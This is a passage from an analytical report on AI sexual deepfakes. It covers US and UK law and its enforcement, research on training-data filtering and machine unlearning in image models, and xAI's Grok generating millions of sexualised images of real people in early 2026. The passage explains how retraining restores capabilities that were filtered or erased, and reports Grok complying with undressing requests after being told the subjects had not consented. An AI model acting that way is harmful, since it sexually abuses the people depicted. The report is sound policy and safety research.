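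Nobody has publicly identified the provider or explained its decision. The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April, which may have made the site a less attractive customer. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) links the closure to an investigation by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, the German magazine Der Spiegel and the research group Bellingcat. The operators mentioned neither the Act nor the investigation. One company's decision closed a site that had outlasted Reddit's ban, several state laws and years of bad publicity.

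Other intermediaries could also withdraw service from nudify sites. The publication Indicator examined 85 of these sites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, while 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. It estimated that this business was worth more than $36 million. Ding and colleagues call these companies critical service providers because the sites depend on them to function. A site that loses its host can look for another, though, and MrDeepFakes might have survived if it had kept its data.

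In August 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. They complained that searches for ways to make sexual deepfakes led straight to the tools without a warning. In a second letter, they asked Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay to find and remove sellers of such tools without waiting for complaints. Neither letter created a legal duty.

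Apple and Google review the apps in their stores and take a share of the revenue, but they were slower to act than that control would suggest. Bellingcat had found that an app promoted at the top of MrDeepFakes was also available in both stores. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a US group that investigates technology companies, reported 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could make a clothed woman appear naked or nearly naked. The apps had been downloaded more than 705 million times and had earned $117 million. Some people presumably downloaded them for ordinary photo editing, so the download count overstates the abuse. After press coverage, both companies removed dozens of the apps.

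### What the Take It Down Act requires

The Senate passed the Take It Down Act without opposition in February 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. In 2024, the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, had found fakes of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women, on deepfake sites.

The Act's criminal ban on publishing intimate images without consent took effect immediately. For what the Act calls a digital forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the image is not a matter of public concern and that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors.

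From 19 May 2026, a covered platform must give people a way to request removal of a non-consensual intimate image, and must take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that this applies to services that "primarily" provide a forum for material from their users, and to websites whose regular business includes publishing such images. The FTC enforces the duty, and a violation can cost a company up to $53,088.

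Like hash matching, the phrase "known identical copies" does not cover new fakes, so a victim has to report each one separately, and the 48 hours begin again. The FTC has recommended hashing to keep removed images from reappearing, according to the National Law Review. Li told Hindi that the Act might correct the failure the X experiment had found, but that survivors would still have to search for the images, report them and repeat the process on the next website. Li also warned that fast compulsory removal could take down other material, an objection that critics of the Act have pressed further.

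### Enforcement up to December 2026

The first conviction under the Take It Down Act came on 7 April 2026, when James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse. He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models installed on one phone, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty*. On 8 September a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, as 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported. The Act's maximum sentences are short enough that the other crimes must account for most of that term. The case shows that prosecutors will use the Act against a serial offender, but it is a poor guide to what someone who posts a single fake can expect.

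On 11 May the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, to remind them of the coming deadline. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore a removal request or offer no way to make one. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of the reporting forms at 16 apps and platforms, which the publication repeated three times between 12 May and the deadline. Such a check can show that a form exists, but not that the platform acts on reports, which X had failed to do in the earlier experiment.

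On 20 May the FTC sent letters to 12 nudify companies, saying that they appeared to offer no way for people to request the removal of images on their services. It said the letters were not formal findings. This is an indirect way to act against a nudify service, because the platform duty concerns removing images after someone has published them. A company might comply by adding a request form and keep selling fakes, unless prosecutors could show that it was publishing them itself.

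In June the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security seized two domains that served one large deepfake site, the first seizure under the Act. The Act lets the government confiscate property used to commit the crime, and a federal judge found probable cause that this included the domains. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* credits Italian police with bringing the site to American attention. French police, using evidence from the US investigation, arrested a man in Nice on 10 June and seized cryptocurrency.

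The New Jersey prosecutors who led the case counted hundreds of thousands of images and videos on the site. TechSpot reports that French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, with 200,000 user accounts and four million views a month. The site's operators had told celebrities who objected that nearly every other famous woman was on it too. The arrest in France matters more than the domain seizure, which only removes the site's address and leaves the operator able to move the files to a new one.

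Sexual deepfakes have been a crime in New York since 2023. On 14 September the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure under state law of 12 websites with fakes of about 1,200 people, mostly public figures. His office believed it was the largest seizure of such sites in history. That may be true by number of sites, but the June case involved far more people, according to French figures. Bragg told victims that his office could act against any site that people could open in Manhattan, wherever it was based.

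Cole, who reported Bragg's announcement, also described X users posting slightly altered pictures of well-known women, with more revealing clothes or a different body shape. Many of the images contain no nudity, so they probably fall outside these laws' definitions of intimate images.

By late September the FTC was still gathering complaints. FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains what victims can do if a platform doesn't respond within 48 hours. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have sued any platform under the Act. That could mean that the large platforms are complying or that cases take time to prepare, and the FTC has published nothing that shows which. It has sent its warnings to 15 large companies and 12 nudify services, but the sites that people reported most often in the copyright study were small.

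Victims still could not sue under federal law. In *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (June 2026), the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, asked supporters to press the House to pass the DEFIANCE Act.

### Five state laws out of 63

Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws from 44 states. Only five, all from 2024 or 2025, explicitly deal with technology companies or their products. The table lists what each of the five does about technology.

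| State and year | What the law does about technology |
|---|---|
| California, 2024 | Requires social media platforms to give users an accessible way to report sexual deepfakes of themselves |
| New York, 2024 | Lets a victim ask a court to order a website to remove an image permanently |
| Tennessee, 2025 | Makes it a crime to possess, distribute or produce software designed to make such material |
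| Arkansas, 2025 | Lets the attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone has used for deepfakes, if it lacked reasonable safeguards |
| Texas, 2025 | Punishes individuals who make intimate deepfakes, and contains an exemption for providers of publicly accessible AI software |

Only two of the five states have laws that could be used against the maker of a tool. Texas is on the list because its law mentions AI companies, but the law exempts them. The California and New York laws, like the federal Act, deal with removal from websites.

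Minnesota's law became the third on 7 May 2026, too late to be included in the count. It forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify a picture or doing it for them. Ding and colleagues read it as covering apps but not the underlying models, so it would not affect a developer that only publishes a model's files. In July xAI, the maker of Grok, asked a federal court to block the law, arguing that it violates free speech. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudify apps and Grok's part in such abuse but agrees with xAI that the law is far too broad.

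## Did safeguards built in before release work? Image and video generators

Most of the laws and platform rules since 2017 deal with images that already exist. The maker of an image generator can act earlier by limiting what the tool can produce. In 2022, OpenAI and Stability AI publicly released image generators four months apart, with similar abilities but very different protections, which allows a first test of whether such limits help.

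### DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1

OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in April 2022 as a hosted model, with safeguards at each stage from training to the finished picture. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company removed violent and sexual images from its hundreds of millions of captioned training images. Without that step, the model would have learned to make explicit images on request, and might have made some by accident in response to innocent requests. The filtering also amplified biases in the remaining data, so OpenAI changed the weight of some images to compensate.

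Other measures applied when people used the tool. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* mentions techniques to prevent it from generating photorealistic faces of real people. Kamachee and colleagues add that OpenAI blocked requests for explicit content or named celebrities and scanned the results for sexual material. Users had to register with an email address and say what they intended to do with the tool, and the company suspended suspicious accounts.

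OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reports that early users had made more than three million images by 18 May. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant but who is responsible anyway*, the company's system flagged 0.05% of them as possible violations and reviewers confirmed 30% of those, or about 1,500 flagged images and 450 confirmed violations. The rate is low, but it covers only images that OpenAI's own system flagged, among users the company had admitted. Researchers later got some sexual images past the filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL·E 2 on a large scale to make intimate fakes of particular people.

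Stability AI published the files of Stable Diffusion 1 in August 2022, after a trial with early users. The release included a licence, a user agreement and a filter that blocked sexual images. None of this was a serious obstacle to abuse, because anyone who downloaded the model could switch off the filter and the company had no practical way to enforce the licence on other people's computers. The training data contained a substantial amount of pornography, and Stability AI reported no tests of how easily the model could make intimate fakes.

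At first, abusers mostly made sexual images of celebrities. In September 2022 a new technique let users teach a model someone's appearance from three to five pictures, and volunteers soon built simple interfaces and model versions that specialised in sexual images. Private individuals then became targets too, and modified versions of Stable Diffusion 1 became the main tools for making intimate imagery with AI.

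The two releases differed in so many ways that the comparison can't show which safeguard mattered most. Several of OpenAI's safeguards, such as prompt filters and account checks, depended on the company running the models on its own servers, but Grok was also hosted and was still abused. OpenAI has kept its layered approach. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes extending the training-data filter to that model, and *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes checks on the written request, any uploaded picture and the result. Yet Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED report that people had used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to alter ordinary photographs of women to show them in bikinis.

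### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion version 1 on LAION-5B, the public collection in which a researcher found child sexual abuse material in December 2023. The collection's publishers had screened it for such material with hashes of known abuse images and with keywords, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025). Some images got through, and the researcher found them 21 months after the collection's release.

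The publishers also scored each picture on how likely it was to be unsuitable for general viewing, and developers could use the scores to leave out sexual images. Stability AI therefore had a basic filter available before it released version 1, and used it for version 2, three months after that release. Other collections besides LAION-5B needed filtering too. Ding and colleagues name LAION-400M and the older ImageNet among the general-purpose collections in which researchers have found pornography, intimate images published without consent or known abuse images.

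An image model can combine subjects it learned from separate pictures, so removing only the illegal images would not solve the problem. Thorn therefore advises developers to keep pictures of children out of any collection that contains adult sexual material.

### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI changed its policy on sexual training images between versions of the same product, which allows a closer comparison than the one with DALL·E 2. Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, was trained on a part of LAION-5B from which the company had filtered adult content. SDXL followed in July 2023, and its technical report gave no details on sexual images in the training data. Kamachee and colleagues infer from the complaints about version 2, and from how people later used SDXL, that the company had gone back to training on sexual images.

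Kamachee and colleagues used Civitai, the largest site for sharing models modified to make adult content, to see what people did with each version. Each uploaded model is labeled with the version it derives from, and the site tags adult material. For each version, the researchers counted the adult-tagged models and calculated their ratio to the other models derived from it. They also searched the site's images for three sexual terms and added up the hits. The site shows at most 100,000 results per search, so the two larger totals are minimums. The last column in the table is calculated from the ratio.

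| Version | Sexual images in the training data | Hits in image searches | Adult-tagged derived models | Ratio to other derived models | Other derived models (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Yes | 179,345 or more | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Mostly removed | 128 | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | Probably | 300,000 or more | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

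People built about 200 times fewer adult-tagged models on version 2 than on version 1, but they also built about 80 times fewer models of other kinds. Relative to those other models, adult-tagged models were therefore only about two and a half times rarer on version 2. The rest of the gap reflects how few people used version 2 at all.

The filter may have caused some of version 2's unpopularity. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned version 2 because it could not generate sexual content. Another complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists' styles, which a filter for sexual images would not explain. Version 1 also had a three-month head start, during which volunteers built tools around it. Filtering reduced adult use by a factor of about 2.5 if all the unpopularity came from other causes, and by a factor of about 200 if the filter caused all of it. The true effect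 lies between these estimates, and Kamachee and colleagues allow that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may have contributed.

SDXL is weaker evidence than it seems. The rebound in adult use is part of the reason for thinking the filtering had lapsed, so it isn't independent evidence of the lapse's effects. The counts also cover all adult material, much of which shows no real person, so they are only a stand-in for intimate fakes.

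### A controlled test of filtering

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) avoided these problems by training the same image model several times on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures. "Unsafe" covered nine categories, including nudity, violence and weapons. They then generated 10,000 images with each version, nine-tenths of them from prompts designed to bring out unsafe content, and judged the results with automatic classifiers. Friedrich works for Black Forest Labs, which makes the open-weight Flux image models.

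In the original collection, 1.2% of the pictures were unsafe, and the model trained on it produced unsafe images 20.6% of the time when somebody was trying to get them. Removing the unsafe pictures lowered this rate to 16.6%, and raising their share to 9.6% increased it to 26.4%. With ordinary prompts, every version produced unsafe images about 1% of the time, so filtering made a difference only against deliberate attempts. Nudity and sexual content changed most consistently with the training data. Standard measures of image quality did not worsen.

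The share of unsafe pictures in the training data mattered more than their number. The researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a collection of about eight million and into one of a million. The model trained on the larger collection produced 20.6% unsafe images, and the model trained on the smaller one produced 26.2%. A developer with a very large collection can therefore gain most of the benefit without finding every unsafe picture, although this reasoning can't apply to child abuse material, which is illegal to hold.

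Most of the unsafe output remained after filtering. When the researchers discarded every training picture that any of four classifiers flagged, 13.6% of the images the model produced were still unsafe. They think the model was combining harmless parts into unsafe scenes. The rate fell to 9.6% with a different text encoder, one trained to disregard unsafe meanings. The text encoder is the component that turns the user's words into numbers for the model. The rate was 23.1% when the model was trained on filtered photographs from the web instead of the mostly AI-made pictures used in the main experiment.

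In this experiment, removing the unsafe pictures cut unsafe output by about a fifth, much less than even the lower estimate from Civitai. Friedrich and colleagues tested what an unmodified model produces across nine kinds of content, while the Civitai figures show which model people chose to build on when they wanted sexual images.

Creţu and colleagues tested the other half of Thorn's advice, removing pictures of children, with a harmless subject as a stand-in for abuse material. Their best automatic detector found about 94% of the pictures of children, which would leave millions in a collection of billions. They concluded that current filtering gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones. The filtering also made the models worse at related harmless subjects, such as playgrounds. An earlier team removed all pictures of people and could not get its model to draw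 anyone, but few users would want an image generator that cannot draw people.

### Why retraining undoes a filter

Filtering the training data removes examples of one subject but leaves the model with general abilities that apply to any picture, such as rendering light, skin and posture and matching images to words. Learning those abilities takes most of the computing used in training. Stability AI needed hundreds of graphics processors and tens of thousands of hours of computing to train the first version of Stable Diffusion. Someone who wants to restore a missing subject only has to train the model further on examples of it, which can take less than an hour on one processor. Filtering therefore protects a hosted model much better than an open-weight one, whose users can do this extra training at home.

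Even people with no bad intentions can weaken a filter. Friedrich and colleagues trained each of their models further on a small set of attractive photographs, all of which their classifiers rated safe. The cleanest model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, nearly the rate of the most contaminated model before the extra training. The researchers suggest that the photographs made the model's images more realistic in general, including the unsafe ones. The cleanest model was still the safest afterwards, but its lead over the most contaminated one had shrunk from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9.

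Machine unlearning takes much less computing than training a new model on filtered data. One approach retrains the model so that a request for the unwanted subject gives the same result as a request for a related but harmless subject. Another trains the model to steer away from whatever the unwanted words would normally produce. Both can suppress a subject well immediately after this training, but the model often retains the underlying information.

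*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) tested seven methods for erasing a subject from Stable Diffusion and found that later training on unrelated pictures could bring the subject back. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, found the same weakness when they erased guns from the model and then trained it on four pictures of a dog. With one widely used method, the success rate for generating a gun rose from 2% to 24%. They traced the problem to parts of the model that ordinary retraining hardly changes. If unlearning alters those parts, later training tends to restore them, so their own method makes its changes elsewhere. With that method, the rate rose only from 0% to 6%. They concede that no method of this type can guarantee resistance to someone who deliberately trains the model on the erased subject.

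Other researchers have tried to make deliberate retraining harder. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a model that loses related harmless abilities as someone restores the forbidden one. *GIFT*, by Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), alternates between training the model to stay good at safe pictures and training it to perform badly on harmful ones. The harmful-picture training also scrambles the model's internal representation of those pictures, so that little is left to recover.

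Abdalla and colleagues then retrained the protected model on sexual images for up to 2,500 steps (each step is one small round of adjustments), and it still produced noise or failed pictures. A model treated with ordinary unlearning recovered quickly. An earlier protective method also withstood the retraining, but it damaged the model's ability to learn harmless subjects. The tests were small, covering one old version of Stable Diffusion, 40 sexual images and one forbidden subject at a time. They also tried to block a painter's style, but that protection was complete only until about step 600, after which the model began to copy its training pictures. A determined abuser can use more images and more steps, and Abdalla and colleagues do not promise full immunity.

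These methods therefore make abuse harder, but nobody has measured how much harder outside the laboratory. Kamachee and colleagues think the same techniques would work on video models, but most research so far has been on still images.

### What the makers of open video models disclose

By 2025, video generators were reaching the quality that image generators had reached in 2022. On 8 October 2025, Kamachee and colleagues searched Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, for general-purpose video models from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. They found ten model families, read the developers' English-language reports and licences, and wrote to all ten developers, but only one replied.

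| Safeguard | Developers that mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual material from the training data | 2 |
| Unlearning or other protection after training | 0 |
| Testing whether the model produces sexual content | 2 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| A licence that forbids intimate fakes | 5 |

The figures for filtering and testing both include the developer that replied, although it gave no details of either. Three developers mention none of the five safeguards. The most common safeguard, a licence, had already proved weak with Stable Diffusion 1. Some developers may have taken precautions without describing them, or may have described them in another language.

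Kamachee and colleagues also compared each family's share of search results on general AI forums with its share on forums for AI-made sexual content. Four families had a larger share on the sexual-content forums in at least one comparison. One of them, which also had the most adult results on Civitai, accounted for 16% of the results on general Reddit forums and 40% on adult ones. Its developer had stated, in a single sentence, that it scored and filtered all its training data for sexual content. Either the filter was weak or users restored the ability by retraining. The developer did not answer questions about it.

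The comparison can't show that the disclosed safeguards made a difference. Cosmos had almost no presence on the adult forums, and its developer was the only one to describe tests for sexual content at any length. But Cosmos is a model for robotics and similar uses, so people looking for sexual videos would have had little interest in it anyway, and some families with no reported safeguards were just as rare there. The results also varied by site. One family's share of adult results was far smaller than its share of general results on Reddit, but more than double that share on Civitai.

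In January 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation reported that the number of photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse it discovered had risen by 26,362% between 2024 and 2025, so the 2024 number must have been small. Many of the videos showed real, recognisable children. Reports involving generative AI to the main US hotline for child exploitation rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, although these include text such as guides to grooming. Neither organisation's figures identify the models abusers used, so they can't be used to estimate how much of the problem better safeguards would have prevented.

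### Sites that distribute modified models

Most people get modified models from a few sites, which can refuse to host them. Civitai reported that in 2024 its users trained 446,000 small add-on models on the site and downloaded 600 million images and videos. Louk cites a count of more than 34,000 downloadable models made to depict identifiable people, 96% of which targeted women.

Kamachee and colleagues quote 404 Media, which called Civitai's May 2025 ban on such models a "major blow" to the makers of this material. Users re-uploaded some of the banned models to Hugging Face, which forbids sexual content made without consent but was slow to respond, so the ban partly moved the models from one site to another.

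The transfer was probably incomplete. Around 5,000 models reappeared on Hugging Face, about one in seven of those that existed before the ban, if the earlier count of 34,000 is a fair guide. That proportion is rough because the two numbers come from different times and a separate archive of Civitai's models also exists. In May 2026, a year after the ban, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models whose names contained terms often associated with intimate fakes, and found more than 29,000. Some of the terms are ordinary words, so the search doesn't show how many of the models were abusive. It does suggest that a ban on depicting real people leaves many general sexual models online, which a user can combine with a photograph.

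### Whether one careless release cancels the others' care

The record gives some support to the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument against one company's restraint. OpenAI's precautions with DALL·E 2 kept comparable abilities out of general circulation for only four months. A passage on the AI Incident Database also quotes a DALL·E 2 risk document in which OpenAI accepted that demonstrating the technology might encourage others to invest in similar tools. If so, even a cautious company may speed up the release of tools by less careful competitors.

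Kamachee and colleagues reply that modest obstacles deter casual abusers, as the research on film piracy suggests. They add that safeguards help keep abusive uses from becoming normal, and that a law can punish people for deliberately breaking a safeguard only if one exists. They regard the pessimistic argument as an excuse for a race to the bottom.

The history of Stable Diffusion suggests a limit to both positions. Version 2's filter restricted what people could do with that model, but it may have prevented few fakes in total, because people who wanted sexual images could stay with version 1. SDXL then gave them a newer model, apparently without that restriction. Had Stability AI kept the filter, they would have had to choose between an older tool and retraining the new one. A safeguard achieves little unless the model improves on existing ones and developers of equally good models add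 safeguards too. When both are true, it delays abusers' access to the improvement.

That condition is hard to meet for video, where ten families of open models were already popular by October 2025. But later models will be better, and their developers will face the same choice. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight image models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year, while the share showing nudity stayed flat. They think this fits with developers filtering sexual images but paying less attention to other harmful content. If so, other developers kept trying to filter sexual images after Stability AI's unfiltered release in 2022.

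## Grok, 2025 to 2026: a known harm returns

Grok was the easiest kind of image generator to correct. xAI ran the model on its own computers and owned X, the network where most of the abusive pictures appeared, so one company could have changed the tool and removed the pictures. By December 2025, sexual deepfakes had been a known problem for eight years, and RAINN had warned about Grok specifically. Even so, the abuse went on for more than two weeks before X applied a restriction to every user, and that restriction did not cover every way of accessing the model.

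### From the first requests to the second patch

In late December 2025 X added a button that let users alter any picture on the site with Grok, without asking the person who posted it. Users could also tag the Grok account in a public reply and describe the change they wanted, and it would post the altered picture in the same thread. Within days large numbers of people were asking Grok to undress women. On 2 January Reuters counted 102 requests in ten minutes to put people into bikinis. Ding and colleagues note that users also gathered in Telegram groups devoted to making such images with Grok.

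On 5 January Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications and online safety regulator, gave X until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. X and xAI both replied on 9 January, and X stopped the Grok account from making or editing images for non-subscribers the same day. Non-subscribers could still use X's own editing button and Grok's separate app and website. The British prime minister's office complained that X had turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service.

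Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. Malaysia's regulator had already written to X twice and objected that the company was relying mainly on users to report abuse. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, attributes the investigation to Ofcom's dissatisfaction with X's first answer.

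On 14 January, California's attorney general announced an inquiry, and X announced wider restrictions. The Grok account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. X would also block users from generating such pictures of real people, but only where the law forbids it. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported this limit at the time. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, another law firm's commentary, attributes X's announcement to mounting pressure from regulators. Ofcom welcomed the announcement but kept its case open.

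### How many images

Grok's account posted its pictures publicly, so outsiders could count them, but nobody outside the company has a complete record of what Grok produced. Three estimates from January 2026 are the best known.

| Who made the estimate | Period | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh, the researcher who had tested Google's search results | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Images the Grok account posted on X | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or undressed someone |
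| The New York Times | Nine days to 8 January | 4.4 million images the account posted | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group | 11 days from 29 December | A random 20,000 of 4.6 million images | About 65%, or 3 million, were sexualised images of women, men or children |

Oh's rate comes from one busy day. If it had held for the nine days the newspaper studied, the total would have been about 1.4 million, reasonably close to the newspaper's 1.8 million. The CCDH's figure of 3 million is higher because it included everyone and treated underwear and swimwear as sexualised, while the newspaper included only women and chose a conservative minimum. The two organisations started from similar totals, and with a random sample of 20,000, chance could move the CCDH's 65% by less than one percentage point.

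None of the three figures is a count of victims. The CCDH did not look at users' requests, so its total includes invented people and adults who altered their own photos. One person may also appear in many pictures. But all three figures leave out anything people made privately in Grok's own app.

The CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the images appeared to show children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes this as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is a stronger claim than the method supports. The estimate is based on about 100 pictures in the sample, so the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone. A picture can also sexualise a child without meeting the legal definition of abuse material. Even 19,000 would be a very large number for 11 days on one mainstream site.

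Three million images in 11 days is about 270,000 a day. At that average rate, Grok's users made roughly a million sexualised images in the four days between Ofcom's first contact on 5 January and the limit to paying users.

### Why control of the model did not help sooner

Rivals' products show that xAI could have refused many of these requests. In mid-January, after the second patch, Reuters reporters tested Grok with photos of themselves and one another, and told it that the person pictured had not agreed. It produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or similar requests, though their filters are imperfect too.

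Grok had no effective check on whether a photo showed a real person who had agreed to the change. xAI's written policy banned pornographic depictions of real people, but the software did not reliably enforce it. xAI had also made permissiveness a selling point with the "spicy" setting it added in August. Grok posted its results in public replies, so each picture reached the victim's own followers and the abuser did not have to find a website to host it. Grok and X combined two parts of Ding and colleagues' map, creation and distribution, which are usually separate businesses.

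Each patch responded to the abuse that reporters and regulators could see. The 9 January limit applied to the public replies, and The New York Times found that it significantly reduced the number of images. This was mostly because fewer people could use the tool, as subscribers were still free to make the same images. The 14 January restrictions closed that gap for the Grok account, but anyone could still make an image on Grok's separate app or website and post it on X. Journalists demonstrated this within days.

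A filter in the model or in the service behind it would have covered every way of using Grok. X instead put most of its restrictions on one account and one site, and applied some of them according to the user's location. Under those, a woman whose photo was on X was protected according to the law where the abuser lived, not where she lived.

Reuters repeated its test in late January, and Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67%, down from 82% in the first round. The requests differed between rounds and the samples were small, so the drop may not reflect a better filter. But Reuters found that the public account was no longer producing such pictures in large numbers. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) still cited the finding that Grok complied even when users said the subjects had not consented.

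Evidence from later in the year is harder to interpret. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on the platform in June. These could be old images that nobody had removed, so the finding is better evidence about xAI's moderation than about its filters.

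Apple had power over the Grok app, which X's patches missed, because iPhone users get it through Apple's store. In January, three US senators publicly asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores. Apple threatened xAI with removal of the Grok app but did not follow through. The threat still mattered because an app store can act in days and doesn't need to prove that anyone broke a law. But Apple had allowed the app's "spicy" setting since August and made the threat only after the scandal.

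### What regulators could reach

Ofcom opened its case under an existing law, the Online Safety Act. Since 17 March 2025 the Act has required platforms to take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, and to take such material down swiftly. Platforms must also reassess the risks before making any significant change to their service. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, summarises the illegal content duties as assessing and managing risk, taking material down and designing for safety. An editing button that let strangers alter anyone's photo looks like a significant change. If X added it without a new risk assessment, it may have broken a rule meant to prevent this kind of episode. Ofcom is investigating whether it did.

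The Act was written for social networks and search engines, and it covers chatbots only partly. In a statement on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said that a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. The duties on illegal content also generally don't cover pictures made in a private conversation, unless users can share them with each other on the service. Ofcom could therefore pursue X over images that people posted there, but it could not investigate the making of illegal images in the standalone Grok app. It was still considering whether the app needed age checks. Similarly, Ofcom had already fined a nudify site by January 2026, but for failing to check users' ages, not for making fake nudes.

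The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, did not face this difficulty, because editing a person's photo means processing their personal data. On 3 February it opened an investigation into how X and xAI had developed and released Grok. The European Commission had opened a case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks.

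Ofcom used its formal powers to demand information from X the week after it opened the case. In February and March, its researchers used X and Grok through accounts and devices that Ofcom managed, an exercise that Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory actions, lists as a behavioural audit. Little more became public until 14 October, when Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reported that some accounts with no proof of age could still reach pornography on X in certain circumstances. X changed its system, and Ofcom dropped its inquiry into X's child-safety duties without making any finding, to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the Grok reports.

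By early December 2026, almost 11 months after opening the case, Ofcom had not said whether X broke the law. It had not issued the provisional notice that must come before a final decision, and had promised only a further update "later this year". X faces a possible fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European case was also unresolved when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December.

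Some of this delay comes from the procedure. Ofcom has to go to court to have a site blocked or to make advertisers and payment providers withdraw from it, and even a temporary order requires about as much evidence as a final one. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety concedes that a court-led process does not allow especially quick action, and suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order companies to take interim steps in urgent cases (Griffiths, 2026). Indonesia and Malaysia acted within days because their governments could block the service themselves. Their blocks put pressure on X but were short. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X gave assurances about its safeguards.

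### New laws, and which are in force

The scandal also changed what the law covered. Britain moved first because Parliament had already passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in the summer of 2025. The act made it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, but the government had not yet brought that section into force. *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiggin, reports that some critics accused ministers of delay and that the Grok controversy prompted them to act. The offence took effect on 6 February 2026. Requesting an undressed picture of an adult without their consent is now a crime even if nobody else sees the result. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), written by two government ministers about pending legislation, states that the government intends to make the offence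 a priority under the Online Safety Act, which would add to platforms' duties.

The UK was also already working on a ban on nudification tools before the scandal peaked. The government announced the ban in December 2025 in its strategy on violence against women and girls, and Baroness Bertin, a member of the House of Lords, pressed for it with an amendment. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for generating intimate images of a person, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or an online service, so the offence covers the files of a specialised model as well as an app.

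Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the maker was supplying the thing for that use, but they do not have to prove what the maker intended. The maker can then escape conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use on people who had not consented. This puts part of the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread version of precaution would, but only for tools that already look designed for the purpose. A court would have to decide whether a general chatbot like Grok qualifies. Hosts are exempt if they didn't know what they were storing and removed it promptly once they found out. The offence has been in force since 29 June, and the Home Office published its guidance for the police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October.

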